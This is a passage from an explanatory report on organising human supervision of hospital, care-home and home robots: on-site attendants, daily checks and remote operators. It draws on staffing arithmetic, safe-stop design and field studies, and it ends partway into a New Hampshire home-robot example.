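# Human supervision of service and care robots: on-site, daily and round-the-clock remote models and the staff they need

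## What a robot's supervisor does, and the three ways to organise the work

Service robots carry meals, medicines, linen and parcels through hospitals, hotels and streets. Care robots work closer to people. They remind older people to take tablets, patrol wards to check for falls or, in designs that few care homes use yet, help people out of bed. Both kinds operate by themselves for most of a working day, but people still supervise them, which means watching them, answering their alerts and freeing them when they get stuck.

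Care providers and robot companies organise supervision in three main ways. Under on-site supervision, a person in the same place as the robot is responsible for watching it, stopping it and fixing problems. Under daily (or periodic) supervision, people check the robot or its records at set times, and nobody watches in between. Under 24/7 remote supervision, someone in another location is on duty at all hours to watch the robots or answer their requests.

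Suppose a robot carrying clean linen through a care home stops at 3 a.m. because a hoist, the wheeled frame that lifts residents out of bed, is blocking the corridor. If the home supervises its robots on-site, the care worker on night duty may find the robot on her round or get an alert on her phone. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a patrol robot in a rehabilitation unit that sends alerts, including those about its own internal failures, to the phones of all the staff. Once the care worker moves the hoist, the robot drives on. The delay is a few minutes if she is free, but much longer if she is helping a resident behind a closed door.

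Under daily supervision, nobody is responsible for noticing the problem before the next check. If that check is at 8 a.m., the robot will have stood in the corridor for five hours, unless someone happens to pass and pushes it aside. Under 24/7 remote supervision, an alert can take only seconds to reach an operator, a person who supervises or helps robots from a distance. The operator looks through the robot's cameras, sees the hoist and searches for another way round. If there is none, the operator has to phone the home, and the same care worker on night duty walks to the corridor.

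### Five duties

The night's work consists of five duties: noticing that something is wrong, understanding what it is, deciding what to do, acting, and taking responsibility for the result. One person may do all five, or several people may share them.

A remote operator can notice only what the robot's sensors and software detect. The operator can learn at once that the wheels have stopped turning, but soup spilled behind the robot or a resident it has frightened in the dark may not appear in the data, though anyone in the corridor would see both. Understanding a situation remotely is similarly limited, because the camera shows a hoist but not whether a colleague left it there for a minute or for the night. Someone can decide what to do from anywhere if they know enough about the place, such as whether the linen can wait until morning.

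The three models differ most in how the supervisor can act. An operator can give the robot advice to carry out or steer it directly, but only a person in the room can move a hoist, wipe a sensor or lift a robot that has tipped over. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), a study of how operators divide their attention between robots, notes that interventions are often physical, such as clearing obstacles or protecting bystanders.

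How often a robot needs someone to help it in person is harder to establish. The best-known figure concerns TUG, a hospital delivery robot made by the Pittsburgh company Aethon. In Yardi's *Medical Robots*, an old, undated article on a software company's blog, Aethon's head of marketing says its remote centre resolves over 97 per cent of alerts without the hospital's help. For the rest, the centre sends a hospital employee to move the bed or the robot. The figure is the manufacturer's own and excludes problems that never triggered an alert.

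It also leaves out the routine handling around each trip. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, point out that staff may still have to load a robot that travels alone, confirm receipt, sort out access problems and recover failed missions. They ran a simulation on 33,079 real transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg. With two robots, support took 56.4 minutes of porters' time a day for every 100 beds, and the porters' longer idle periods shrank by 11.5 minutes. They assumed the handling times, so the exact minutes matter less than the finding that support work can take more time than a robot frees.

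Answering for the result means that a particular person or organisation accepts responsibility for what happened and for preventing a repeat. This can be done remotely, but it can be harder when staff have different employers. The operator may work for the robot's maker and the care worker for the home, and the law places additional duties on each.

### Where the supervisor is, and how long the robot may go unwatched

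The three regimes differ in where the supervisor is and, independently, in how long the robot may go unwatched. An operator on duty at 3 a.m. may have no picture of the robot on screen until an alert arrives, so the useful measure is the longest a problem can go before someone responsible for handling it learns of it.

| | Someone can respond whenever the robot is working | People check only at set times |
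|---|---|---|
| Supervisor in the same place | On-site supervision | Daily supervision, by a visit or a round |
| Supervisor at a distance | 24/7 remote supervision | Daily supervision, by reading records or a scheduled video session |

Daily supervision follows a schedule regardless of where the supervisor works, so it fills two cells of the grid, on-site and remote. A technician who visits each morning and an engineer who reads the night's error log from another city both leave the robot unsupervised between checks.

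The three-way division is a way to group practices and does not come from a standard. The personal care robot standard from the international standards body ISO (2014) classifies the machines themselves, as mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and person carriers. A later standard (ISO, 2023) sets requirements for the safety management system of an organisation that provides services with robots among trained and untrained people.

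Real deployments mix the regimes. Aethon's centre in Pittsburgh monitors all TUGs day and night, by Yardi's account, but hospitals also use their own staff. At Froedtert Hospital in Milwaukee, a member of the cleaning and linen team monitors five TUGs for problems from a workstation or tablet, according to Health Facilities Management's *Robots aid Froedtert Hospital's EVS team*. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found through fieldwork that street delivery robots depended on field operators in the street, on shop and restaurant staff, and on oversight through the delivery platform. Shop staff loaded the robots, dealt with capacity problems and confirmed deliveries in separate apps, and the platform sent repeated alerts or automated calls if they were slow. Such staff are in practice attendants, people on-site who look after a robot alongside their other work, even if they don't have the title.

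### Continuous watching and exception-based supervision

A supervisor on duty can work by continuous watching or by exception-based supervision. In continuous watching, the operator follows live video or status and must notice trouble unaided. Many control rooms put the camera feeds of several robots side by side on one screen for this purpose. In exception-based supervision, the robot or its software calls the operator only to report a problem. Communications of the ACM described one such centre in Singapore, where 14 remote operators at the company Cognicept received an alert when a customer's robot ran into difficulty. People in the same building can also work this way, as nurses do when the patrol robot alerts their phones.

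Continuous watching fails when the operator's attention lapses. Zhou and colleagues recorded where people looked while they watched two robots at work. The patterns differed between participants and between scenarios, so a screen layout that suits one operator may distract another. Exception-based supervision spares the operator the strain of constant attention and lets one person cover more robots, but it depends on the robot's ability to detect its own problems.

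The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, a method for detecting when a robot needs human help. The software requests help when the situation is unfamiliar or the risk of failure is high. It runs several versions of its control policy side by side, and strong disagreement between them signals an unfamiliar situation. It measures risk with a learned estimate of the probability that the task will fail. If the policies all agree on the same mistake and the risk estimate is low, the robot sends no request, and an operator who waits for alerts will learn of the failure from a telephone call or at the next check.

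Too many alerts are also a problem, because staff who receive constant false alarms may switch the system off. In *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) recommend that early deployments report only a few well-defined events, such as a possible fall or a failed docking at the charger, each with a severity level and a human-readable reason.

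### Remote assistance and teleoperation

An operator who decides to act can use remote assistance or teleoperation. In remote assistance, the operator gives information or approves a choice while the robot keeps control of its own movement. In teleoperation, the operator directly controls that movement from a distance. The terms are most developed for road vehicles. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites SAE J3016, an engineering standard for driving automation, which defines remote assistance as advice to a driverless vehicle when it meets an event its software cannot manage. For example, the operator might click points on a map, and the vehicle works out the steering and braking needed to reach them.

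Advice is usually much quicker than manual steering, because the operator only gives a short command such as "wait" or "bypass from left" (*Guiding, not Driving*, 2025). It also leaves obstacle avoidance with the robot, which matters if the video arrives late. Direct control remains useful where the software has no good option to offer. In *Levels of automation for a mobile robot teleoperated by a caregiver*, 20 participants played a caregiver guiding a robot through a mock home. They performed better with more automation when the task was simple and with less when it was complex. Workload and awareness of the situation followed the same pattern. This small study is modest evidence, but it suggests that operators should have both methods.

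Experts who contributed to *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described how a vehicle and a remote operator exchange control. The vehicle detects a problem and notifies the operator while it brings itself to a safe state. The operator takes over, guides it past the difficulty and requests a return to self-driving. The vehicle then checks its confidence before it resumes. The linen robot could follow the same sequence. Between the alert and the operator's first command, what happens depends on how the robot behaves while it waits.

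### The safe stop

A safe stop is the state a robot enters by itself when it cannot continue and no person has answered. A human must notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, and reach the robot or take control of it before the stop ceases to be safe. *Physical AI* likewise says that a robot needs a safe waiting behaviour if human help takes longer than the remaining safety margin.

This behaviour is easy to provide for a trolley on wheels, which brakes and stands still. In a wide corridor it can stay there until morning, but stopping is not harmless everywhere. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) observe that the usual fallback of automated vehicles relies on the surroundings being able to adapt to a stationary object. Among the incidents they list is a food delivery vehicle that blocked a fire truck in 2025.

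While Toyota was developing medicine-carrying robots for Toyota Memorial Hospital, the robots stopped in narrow corridors when a bed came the other way. According to Toyota's *Robots Carrying Medicine in Place of Humans!*, a bed and a robot need about 2.3 metres to pass comfortably, and one of the corridors measured about 2.1. The company installed 242 ceiling cameras so that a server can check a narrow corridor before a robot enters and make the robot wait outside if a bed is coming. This removed one reason for operators to rescue robots, whereas faster operators would only have shortened each rescue. The hospital's 24 robots now make about 170 trips a day.

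A robot holding a person cannot simply stop and wait. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, warn that a rule that withdraws a robot's authority to act halfway through a transfer from bed to wheelchair may cause the injury it was meant to prevent. They draw on an engineering standard with three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 slows the machine under control and then cuts the power, and category 2 stops it under control and keeps the power on. The difference matters greatly for any robot that needs power to hold up a load or itself. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the safe state for a two-legged robot is standing in balance, because a humanoid without power collapses.

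For the transfer, Eide and Holt propose that the robot switch to a restricted mode, slow down and continue only as far as a safe intermediate state, for instance with the patient back in a supported position. It then asks a qualified person to take over, and that person has a fixed time to respond. If nobody comes, the robot makes a controlled stop of category 1 or 2. A collision or excessive force may still require an immediate power cut.

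In a companion paper in *CRAB-H*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose that, during the same task, the robot would have to begin supporting a patient within 150 milliseconds of detecting a lean of more than 8 degrees from the planned movement. No human reacts that fast, whether on site or remote, so the robot must catch the patient itself. A person must then relieve the robot, so the proposal requires a qualified care worker to be present throughout every transfer. Both papers are drafts from a company that develops governance tools, written without deployment data to test the thresholds, but the argument for having a care worker present does not depend on the exact figures.

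It suggests that supervision should depend more on the task than on the machine. Eide and Holt note that one robot may deliver meals and move patients in the same building, and that the active part of a transfer typically lasts under 90 seconds. A care home could require an attendant at the bedside for that part and supervise the same robot remotely while it delivers meals.

### Care homes and private homes

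The building also determines who can complete the last step of a rescue. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compare residential care homes with private homes as places for robots. Care homes usually have staff on-site, with scheduled rounds and set procedures for escalating problems, and nurses and care workers can reset or reposition a robot if they have been trained. Layouts repeat from room to room, and some technical support is available. But corridors fill with walkers, wheelchairs and hoists, and evacuation rules restrict where a large robot may wait. The linen robot's five hours in the corridor could therefore be a fire-safety problem as well as a late delivery.

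On-site staff do not always have time to help a robot. Toyota Times reports that a hospital where Toyota tried its delivery robots wanted them in its emergency ward partly because very few staff work there at night. That shortage also leaves few people free to help when a robot gets stuck.

A private home has no formal staff. Relatives, visiting carers and community services support the resident, often with long gaps between visits, and technical help comes by telephone or from whoever lives nearby. If a robot stops across a bathroom door at 3 a.m., the resident may be the only person there, and may walk with a frame and be unable to push it aside. A remote operator can talk to the resident and try to drive the robot clear, but has no night worker to call if that fails.

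Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore rely heavily on the robot's design to deal with faults. When spoken interaction fails, the robot should show a prompt on its screen and retry before it passes the problem to a human. If the network goes down, its basic local functions should keep working, and it should show clearly which services are unavailable. They also want trials to measure how long a system takes to recover from a fault, as well as its accuracy. In a private home, recovery can take until someone next visits, so the robot has to stop in a place and posture that will stay safe until then.

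## On-site supervision: attendants, care staff and physical rescue

On-site supervision takes two forms. In the first, a dedicated attendant has no other duties and stays with the robot or within sight of it. In the second, a nurse, care worker, porter or kitchen worker looks after the robot alongside their main job and goes to it when needed. Robot makers tend to use dedicated attendants in trials and expect the customer's staff to take over afterwards.

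In Asia Times (2026), Giulia De Togni of the University of Edinburgh describes watching a humanoid robot lift a mannequin from a bed in a Tokyo laboratory, a test that the engineers had repeated hundreds of times with mixed results. For many of the robots she saw in Japan, the developers had cleared the floor, adjusted the lighting and kept engineers close by to step in. Dedicated attendants also work in public. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* describes field operators who quietly followed street delivery robots for their whole routes, although the robots seemed to be travelling alone.

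A dedicated attendant can react within seconds, but providing one for every robot will usually require more labour than the robot saves. A dedicated attendant makes sense while a maker is still finding faults, or during a short, risky task such as transferring a person out of bed. For everyday deliveries, the case for a robot depends on whether staff can look after it between their other duties.

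### A shift with the robot

*Lio* (Mišeikis, Caroni and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Swiss company F&P Robotics prepares a facility for Lio, its care robot with an arm. The facility makes one person responsible for operating the robot. The company then introduces staff to what the robot can and cannot do, and gives a smaller group longer training in operating it, restarting it, charging it by hand and using its control screens.

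This smaller group is responsible for the start-up check. Lio's nursing screen shows them the robot's location, battery level, current task and past actions. They would be wise to test the emergency stop as well, because Lio's makers recorded errors in which the robot did not detect a press.

Loading and unloading take little skill but involve many people. In the hospital pharmacy described in *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* (2026), staff pack infusion bags by ward, place them in the robot's boxes and enter the destination on its screen. Someone on each ward then empties the right box. Everyone who sends or receives goods needs a few minutes' instruction, including agency staff and people who work only at night.

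Anyone can block a robot's route. In *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021) report that employees of a Danish hospital left boxes and containers in a basement corridor without realising that these would stop the robots. If nobody moved the obstacle, a robot could stand there until its battery ran down. The hospital marked robot lanes at the junctions, but the robots left the lanes to steer around people and objects. Porters, cleaners and tradespeople who never use a robot still need to know where it drives and what makes it stop.

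Anyone nearby should also be able to stop the robot. Lio has an emergency button on the back of its base. Pressing it stops the robot and frees the base and arm so that a person can move them by hand. Releasing it returns the robot to normal operation. Staff therefore need to learn how to press the button and to check that the way is clear before they release it.

Freeing a stuck robot may only require moving a chair. Lio asks people nearby for help when something blocks its path, and any member of staff can respond. The trained group restarts it or returns it to its charger after a fault. Moxi, an American hospital delivery robot, weighs 300 pounds (about 136 kilograms), so staff need to know how to roll a robot this heavy and must not try to lift it.

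Staff who clean a robot need training in the building's infection rules as well as in the robot itself. Nurses interviewed by Ohneberg and Stöbich (2025) at two German hospitals expected that they would have to clean a robot after it had been in contact with patients. Robots often charge automatically, but staff have to step in if a trolley blocks the charging point.

Whoever deals with a fault should note where it happened, what the robot was doing and what fixed it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that logging tools fit the roles and records that care workers already have, so that staff can adjust the robot without a specialist. At the end of the shift, the attendant tells the next team where the robot is, what it is carrying, which faults remain and who now looks after it. A line in the usual handover notes is enough, but without it the night team may not know that they are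 responsible for the robot.

### Hospital staff who look after robots

The Danish hospital bought its robots in 2016 to pull heavy carts of cutlery through the basement and spare the kitchen staff the strain. In May 2020, Tornbjerg and Kanstrup interviewed 26 employees, 16 of them from the kitchen, and observed two robots at work. Eight of the 16 kitchen workers were doing the robots' jobs themselves because they could not rely on the machines. A tablet showed them where each robot was but not what it was doing. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup conclude that the kitchen staff had become caretakers of robots that were supposed to reduce their work.

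The porters who shared the corridor gained nothing from the robots and had to queue behind them. Some switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. The kitchen staff then dealt with the failed deliveries, often without knowing whether the cause was a technical fault or a colleague. A pilot might have revealed the conflict earlier, but the hospital had not run one.

The study did not time the extra work, and a narrow basement with mixed traffic is a difficult setting for a robot. But Tornbjerg Eriksen (2023), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work*, also found a heavier staff workload in fieldwork at three Danish hospitals. She recommends dividing responsibility for the robots clearly and providing dedicated support personnel. A hospital that follows this advice has to include those staff in the robots' cost.

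Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* describes a pilot of up to 14 Moxi robots at MultiCare hospitals in Washington state. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse at Good Samaritan Hospital, said Moxi got lost, had trouble with lifts and eventually needed a handler to accompany it. Nurses there stopped sending blood samples by robot because a late sample meant drawing blood again from a critically ill patient. Good Samaritan stopped using Moxi in July 2024, and Tacoma General, another MultiCare hospital, did so in August 2025.

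Only a few nurses spoke to Proof News, and one said the robot had arrived during a dispute over staffing. Diligent Robotics, Moxi's maker, says that it kept engineers at the MultiCare hospitals for an extended period and that early deployments like these helped it improve the product. This supports one of the nurses' points, that the robots there needed people from the maker on site as well as the hospital's own staff. The company reports that Moxi has completed more than 1.3 million tasks across more than 25 hospital systems. Reporters contacted 14 hospitals that had used Moxi; five confirmed that they still did, and the rest did not reply.

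Whether staff can absorb the work depends heavily on the ward. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) is an ethnographic study of a delivery robot in one hospital. According to Boinot's summary in *A robot as a co-worker?*, staff on the postnatal unit got on better with the robot than staff who used the same robot on units with more emergencies. The postnatal unit was the only one where someone had time for the robot, because it had fewer interruptions and a maintenance worker was always there to load the linen.

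In *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant* (2024), nurses in focus groups did not mind that a ward robot took a long time to deliver ordinary items, though they were more cautious about medicines. The robot sometimes needed several attempts, and nurses had to assign it every task. According to *Nursing Robots Can Reduce Nursing Workload in General Adult Wards* (2025), most nursing managers say that robots can reduce nurses' workload. The 12 nursing staff whom Ohneberg and Stöbich interviewed also saw a use for robots that fetch and carry, but they worried about extra work, including teaching patients to use the machine. They had watched videos of the robot but had not yet worked with it.

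### James Wright's fieldwork in a Japanese care home

The best-known study of care robots in daily use is by the anthropologist James Wright. In *Relatives and Robots*, an interview published by AAGE, a research association on ageing, he says he spent three months with engineers on Japan's national care robot project and seven months in a care home he calls Sakura. He observed the home before the robots arrived, while staff used them and after they were removed. The robots were Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a robotic seal that responds to touch and sound; and Pepper, a humanoid that led recreation sessions.

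Staff had to clean, store, maintain, update and move the robots, and the plans had included none of this work. This manual work displaced the skilled part of care, which is talking to residents and building relationships with them. Marshall (2023), reviewing Wright's book, adds that the robots were of little use to residents unless a staff member took part. A recreation session with Pepper therefore occupied a care worker as well as the robot.

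The care workers rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots, although over 80 per cent of them reported back pain, which should have made it the easiest to justify. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that the machine moved residents "like a piece of luggage". Allison (2024), in a review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, reports that after six-week trials the home's director decided that none of the three had saved enough staff time. The home later bought robotic vacuum cleaners, which also need staff to empty and rescue them but took over a job that the care workers were glad to lose.

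Wright studied one home, did not measure the work in minutes and finished his fieldwork by 2020. Robots have since become much better at navigation and conversation, so they should need less help with these. Better software does little to reduce the work of wiping them down, finding somewhere to store them or wheeling them to the right room. Social Europe's *Robots in social care*, written for a European federation of public service unions, argues more broadly that robots in Japan shifted staff from caring for people to supervising machines. The federation has an interest in the matter, but the description fits Sakura.

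### What six short rescues cost

Much of this work comes in tasks too short to put on a rota. Even a five-minute rescue can be disruptive, because it falls to people who are already interrupted constantly. Riek, a robotics researcher at the University of California, San Diego, notes that emergency department staff are interrupted as often as every six minutes, which raises the risk of errors.

If a care home's delivery robots make 40 trips a day and need six rescues of five minutes each, the rescues take 30 minutes of care time a day. The table compares this with the time the robots save. All the inputs are illustrative, but a rate of about one rescue in every seven trips is close to an early result for Lio, which failed to complete about 27 of 186 planned deliveries in a rehabilitation clinic in early 2020.

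| Item | Illustrative assumption | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Walking saved | 40 trips at 3 minutes | +120 |
| Extra handling at each end | 40 trips at 1 minute | −40 |
| Start-up, cleaning and charging | Fixed amount | −20 |
| Rescues | 6 at 5 minutes | −30 |
| Getting back to the interrupted task | 6 at 2 minutes | −12 |
| **Time left for care** | | **+18** |

The robots save two hours of walking, which leaves a net gain of 60 minutes before any rescues. Each rescue takes seven minutes, including the return to the interrupted task. The home therefore gains 18 minutes with six rescues a day and four minutes with eight, but loses three minutes with nine. A home can run the same calculation with its own figures after keeping a tally for a week.

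The time saved comes in three-minute pieces scattered over the day, which are hard to turn into a walk or a proper conversation with a resident. Staff lose time whenever a robot stops, perhaps while they are helping someone to wash. The staff who lose time may not be the ones who save it, as in the Danish basement, so some can be worse off even when the robots save time overall.

Rescuing robots may take less staff time than routine support. In the hospital simulation by Siwek and Świetlicka, two per cent of trips fail and a recovery takes 12 minutes on average, which is about 15 seconds when spread over all trips. A robot carrying a laboratory specimen also needs roughly two minutes of coordination and two minutes of staff help with cleaning on every trip, besides loading and unloading. On these assumed times, a hospital that counts only breakdowns misses most of the work. Simulated staff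 time rose almost in proportion to the number of robots, from about 29 minutes a day per 100 beds with one robot to about 100 minutes with four. With two robots, the share of urgent requests that were late or incomplete was 0.82 percentage points higher than with human porters alone.

The walking still matters. Sommer, Kasbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing*, counted 1,830 transports by nurses during seven days of observation in two rural Bavarian clinics, or about 260 a day. A robot that took over a good share of these trips and seldom needed help would save nurses a lot of time.

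### When on-site staff cost little extra

However, a care home has to keep staff in the building whether or not it has robots. If a care worker has five minutes free, a rescue costs the home nothing extra, while a remote operator has to be paid for the whole shift. If the robot breaks down completely, on-site staff can also unload the linen and finish the delivery themselves.

Care staff also know which residents get up at night, who is frightened of the robot and whose door it must not block. Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics at the University of Pennsylvania, told Proof News that a nurse walking through a hospital may also see a patient struggling or hear someone gasping, which a delivery robot will not do.

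On-site staff can rescue a robot only when somebody is free, which is much less certain at night. Siwek and Świetlicka gave their simulated hospital eight porters by day and two at night, close to the smallest roster that met their punctuality targets. A rescue that needs one porter therefore occupies an eighth of the day team but half of the night team.

The chance that nobody can come rises even faster. Suppose each member of staff is busy half of the time, independently of the others. With eight people on duty, all of them are busy at once less than 0.5% of the time. With two people, this rises to 25%, and with one, to 50%. Real nights are likely to be worse than this, because a fall or a resident who needs two people to lift them occupies both workers at once.

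A care home can hold back linen and other non-urgent trips until morning, or have robots wait at night where they block nothing. These measures protect the staff, but they take away the robots' help when the team is smallest. If a robot carries urgent medicines or samples, the home needs enough night staff to finish the delivery by hand, and it cannot count that labour as saved.

### Dividing the work between the floor and a remote operator

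An employer can also split the attendant's job, so that the person on the floor does only the work that requires hands. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of two people who supervise twelve robots in this way. The robots are being trained on laboratory tasks, such as moving test tubes between racks or putting a beaker in a refrigerator, and the human corrections become data for improving the robots' software.

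A Floor Operator walks among the robots and watches them. When one is about to fail, the operator presses a key on a portable keyboard to request a takeover. The system notifies a Teleoperator, who sits elsewhere, and sends the robot's camera picture to the Teleoperator's virtual reality headset. The Teleoperator then guides the robot's movements until it recovers. If the objects need rearranging, the software locks the robot so that the Floor Operator can reach in safely and reset the scene.

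Splitting the work between a Teleoperator and a Floor Operator reduces training as well as walking. A skilled Teleoperator may need weeks or months to learn smooth and consistent movements, such as slowing down just before a test tube enters its hole. The Floor Operator does not need that skill, but learns from hours of watching when the robots are likely to fail. Zhai and colleagues use the Floor Operator's key presses to train software to predict when a takeover is necessary.

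The ratio of two people to twelve robots would not work in a care home. In the laboratory, a failure provides useful data, and the worst result is usually a dropped tube. The robots are also close enough together for one person to watch, whereas delivery robots in a care home spread out over several floors. Above all, the Floor Operator has no other job. A care worker could physically reset robots between other duties but could not also watch them all the time. A care home that copied this division of work would therefore need a remote operator or reliable software to detect problems and call the care worker.

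## Daily checks and scheduled sessions, including robots in private homes

Daily supervision takes far less labour than posting an attendant beside each robot or staffing a remote centre around the clock. One technician can check many robots in a morning, and nobody has to work after hours. However, a fault may go unnoticed until the next check. This delay matters little for a robot vacuum cleaner, but it may be unacceptable for a robot that warns when someone is about to fall.

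### What happens at a check

A technician who checks a reminder robot in someone's flat usually starts with the past day's records, using the battery level to see whether the robot has charged and the error log to see where it got stuck. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend recording how often the robot docks successfully at its charger, how often it mistakenly reacts as if someone had spoken to it, and how many alerts it sends. One failed docking may only mean that a slipper was in the way, but three in a week suggest that a rug has moved or a contact has worn out.

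The technician also has to treat a missing record as a fault, because a robot without power or a network connection cannot send one. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (Kian, Ignatova and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates this part of the check for a small tabletop robot that guides therapy exercises at home. When expected data fail to arrive, the software alerts the user and the researchers, and the user repeats the exercise.

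Next, the technician does a test run, for example by sending the robot from its charger to the kitchen and back with one spoken reminder. This can reveal a jammed wheel that does not appear in the previous day's log. In a private home, the technician should ask the resident first, since somebody may be standing in the robot's way. The technician should install software updates before the test run, because an update that breaks something could otherwise leave the robot out of action until the next day.

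Some faults do not appear in a robot's log. Arthanat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging*, report on home trials of a robot that reminds people with dementia to take medicines, eat and exercise. One participant said the robot's volume would drop until it was hard to hear, but a log could still have listed every reminder as delivered. In another home, housekeeping staff moved the furniture, which disrupted the robot's navigation. A phone call would reveal the low volume. Cleaning and worn parts need a visit, and rearranged furniture may need one too.

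With office-hours support, someone answers requests only during working hours, such as nine to five on weekdays. With booked sessions, the user chooses a time for a person to connect to the robot, usually to do a particular job. The robot can also follow its own timetable. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues conclude from field studies that people use robots more when activities happen at fixed times. A timetable also helps the technician, who can check for faults at half past nine, before a ten o'clock exercise session.

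### How long a fault waits

If checks are T hours apart and a fault is equally likely at any moment, it waits T/2 hours on average and T hours at worst. With one check every 24 hours, a fault that raises no alarm therefore waits 12 hours on average. If the robot runs for M hours on average between serious faults, the share of time it is in working order, its availability, is:

availability = M / (M + T/2)

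In a trial of an inspection robot, serious faults came every 78 hours of operation. At that rate, with one check a day, a fault waits 12 hours on average, so availability is 78/(78 + 12), or about 87 per cent. If someone responds within ten minutes at any hour, availability rises above 99 per cent. The table applies the same method to other timetables.

| Arrangement | Average wait | Longest wait | Availability |
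|---|---|---|---|
| Response in ten minutes, day and night | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 99.8% |
| Two checks a day, 12 hours apart | 6 hours | 12 hours | 93% |
| One check a day, seven days a week | 12 hours | 24 hours | 87% |
| Immediate response, weekdays from 9 to 5 | 15 hours | 64 hours | 84% |
| One check a day, weekdays only | 22 hours | 72 hours | 78% |

When a robot is checked once each weekday, weekends account for most of the average time a fault waits to be found. The gap between Friday's check and Monday's takes up three-sevenths of the week, and a fault that occurs in it waits 36 hours on average. Even a support line that answers immediately throughout the working day, Monday to Friday, leaves a longer average wait than one check every day of the week. A household with such a line might gain more from a five-minute check on Saturday and Sunday than from longer weekday hours.

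The calculation assumes that the robot runs day and night, that faults occur at random without raising an alarm, and that repair takes no time once somebody has found the fault. If the repair needs a visit, the robot may be out of action for another day or more. Faults also tend to cluster in practice, and a robot that fails again an hour after the morning check stays out of action for 23 hours until the next one, nearly twice the average.

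At 87 per cent availability, the robot fails nearly twice a week and stays down for half a day each time. Either doubling the number of checks or halving the failure rate would raise availability to 93 per cent. A maker can therefore compensate for infrequent checks by making its robots more reliable, provided it knows how often they fail.

### What long deployments recorded

*AutoInspect* (Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the 78 hours. It describes a four-legged Spot robot that spent 49 days at a robotics test facility in Oxfordshire in 2023. On weekdays the robot walked an inspection round at 11:00 and 15:00, measuring temperature and humidity and taking pictures. People intervened 25 times. Twelve interventions were minor, such as editing the map. In nine, someone restarted part of the software or told the robot where it was, and in the other four someone restarted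 all the software or the computer it ran on. The paper reports an average of 78 hours between interventions, excluding the minor ones.

The robot spent most of those hours on its charger. Its missions took only 13 hours, so the 13 more serious interventions average about one per hour of work. If faults arise mainly while a robot is working, a care robot that moves around for several hours a day could need help much more often than every 78 hours.

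In 2024 the team ran the robot for 35 days in the hall of the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor. It needed 16 interventions, ten of them minor, and the average time between the other six rose to 140 hours. Five times, someone had to restart the whole system because a program sometimes shut everything down when operators reconnected to check on the robot. A technician who logs in each morning should therefore confirm that the robot still works before logging out.

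In *Sobi*, Stuede, Westermann and colleagues (2021) describe a guide robot at Leibniz University Hannover that had remote help from supervisors during office hours. It patrolled one floor from nine to five on the 12 working days of a 16-day trial. When it could not find a way forward or lost its position, it first tried to recover by waiting, reversing, turning slowly or restarting software. If that failed, it sent its supervisors an instant message with a link. Whoever opened the link could steer the robot using its cameras or mark its position on a map, then confirm that the problem was over. The robot made nine such requests, and an answer usually took less than a minute. With only one check a day, each of these problems could have stopped the robot for the rest of the day.

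Sobi also needed four interventions that it had not requested. Twice its software failed to send it to the charger, and once several programs restarted repeatedly. Staff fixed these three faults remotely. The fourth time, the robot missed its charging station and shut down, and someone had to go and switch it on. Including the requests, people stepped in 13 times in about 65 hours of driving, or once every five hours.

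The longest record from a care facility is older and comes from *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016). Its robot guided visitors, gave residents information and accompanied walking therapy in a large home for older people in Vienna. The robot's longest run without a breakdown or an unrequested visit from an expert was just over seven days in 2014 and just over 15 in 2015. The 2015 trial consisted of five runs totalling 27 days, an average of between five and six days each. The robot spent a little over half of its permitted working hours on its tasks.

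These run lengths do not account for help from bystanders. When the robot's bumper touched something, a safety switch cut off its drive, and the robot asked people nearby to push it clear. In the 2015 trials, at the care home and an office, 177 of 325 such attempts succeeded.

More recent studies in private homes also relied on help from people in the house. *Co-STAR* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) placed a robot in the homes of nine people with dementia for a week to lead mental exercises and conversation. The participants completed nearly half of the daily sessions, which the researchers say is more than is typical when a family carer leads the therapy. Relatives often helped to start a session. A technician who sees a missed session in the log would have to phone to find out whether the robot failed, nobody was there to help, or the person did not want to take part.

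Kian and colleagues lent their tabletop robot to four women in their twenties for six weeks. The women found the system easy to use, but all four ran into technical faults. The robot would not connect or switch on, its speech broke off, or the software lost what they had typed. Several found restarting the robot confusing and wanted instructions with pictures. A person with memory loss would probably find this harder. The researchers now give priority to tools for diagnosing and repairing faults remotely, since nobody from the laboratory is in the home to help.

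### A Stretch robot in New Hampshire

Brenda and Brian Marquis live in a flat in Durham, New Hampshire, with a wheeled robot they call Robbie. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* describes it as a Stretch 4, which sells for nearly $30,000. Brian, 59, has a brain injury and dementia. Several times a day, Robbie leaves its charger between the kitchen and the bedroom to prompt him to eat, drink, take his medicine or exercise. When he goes into the bathroom, it reminds him to wash.

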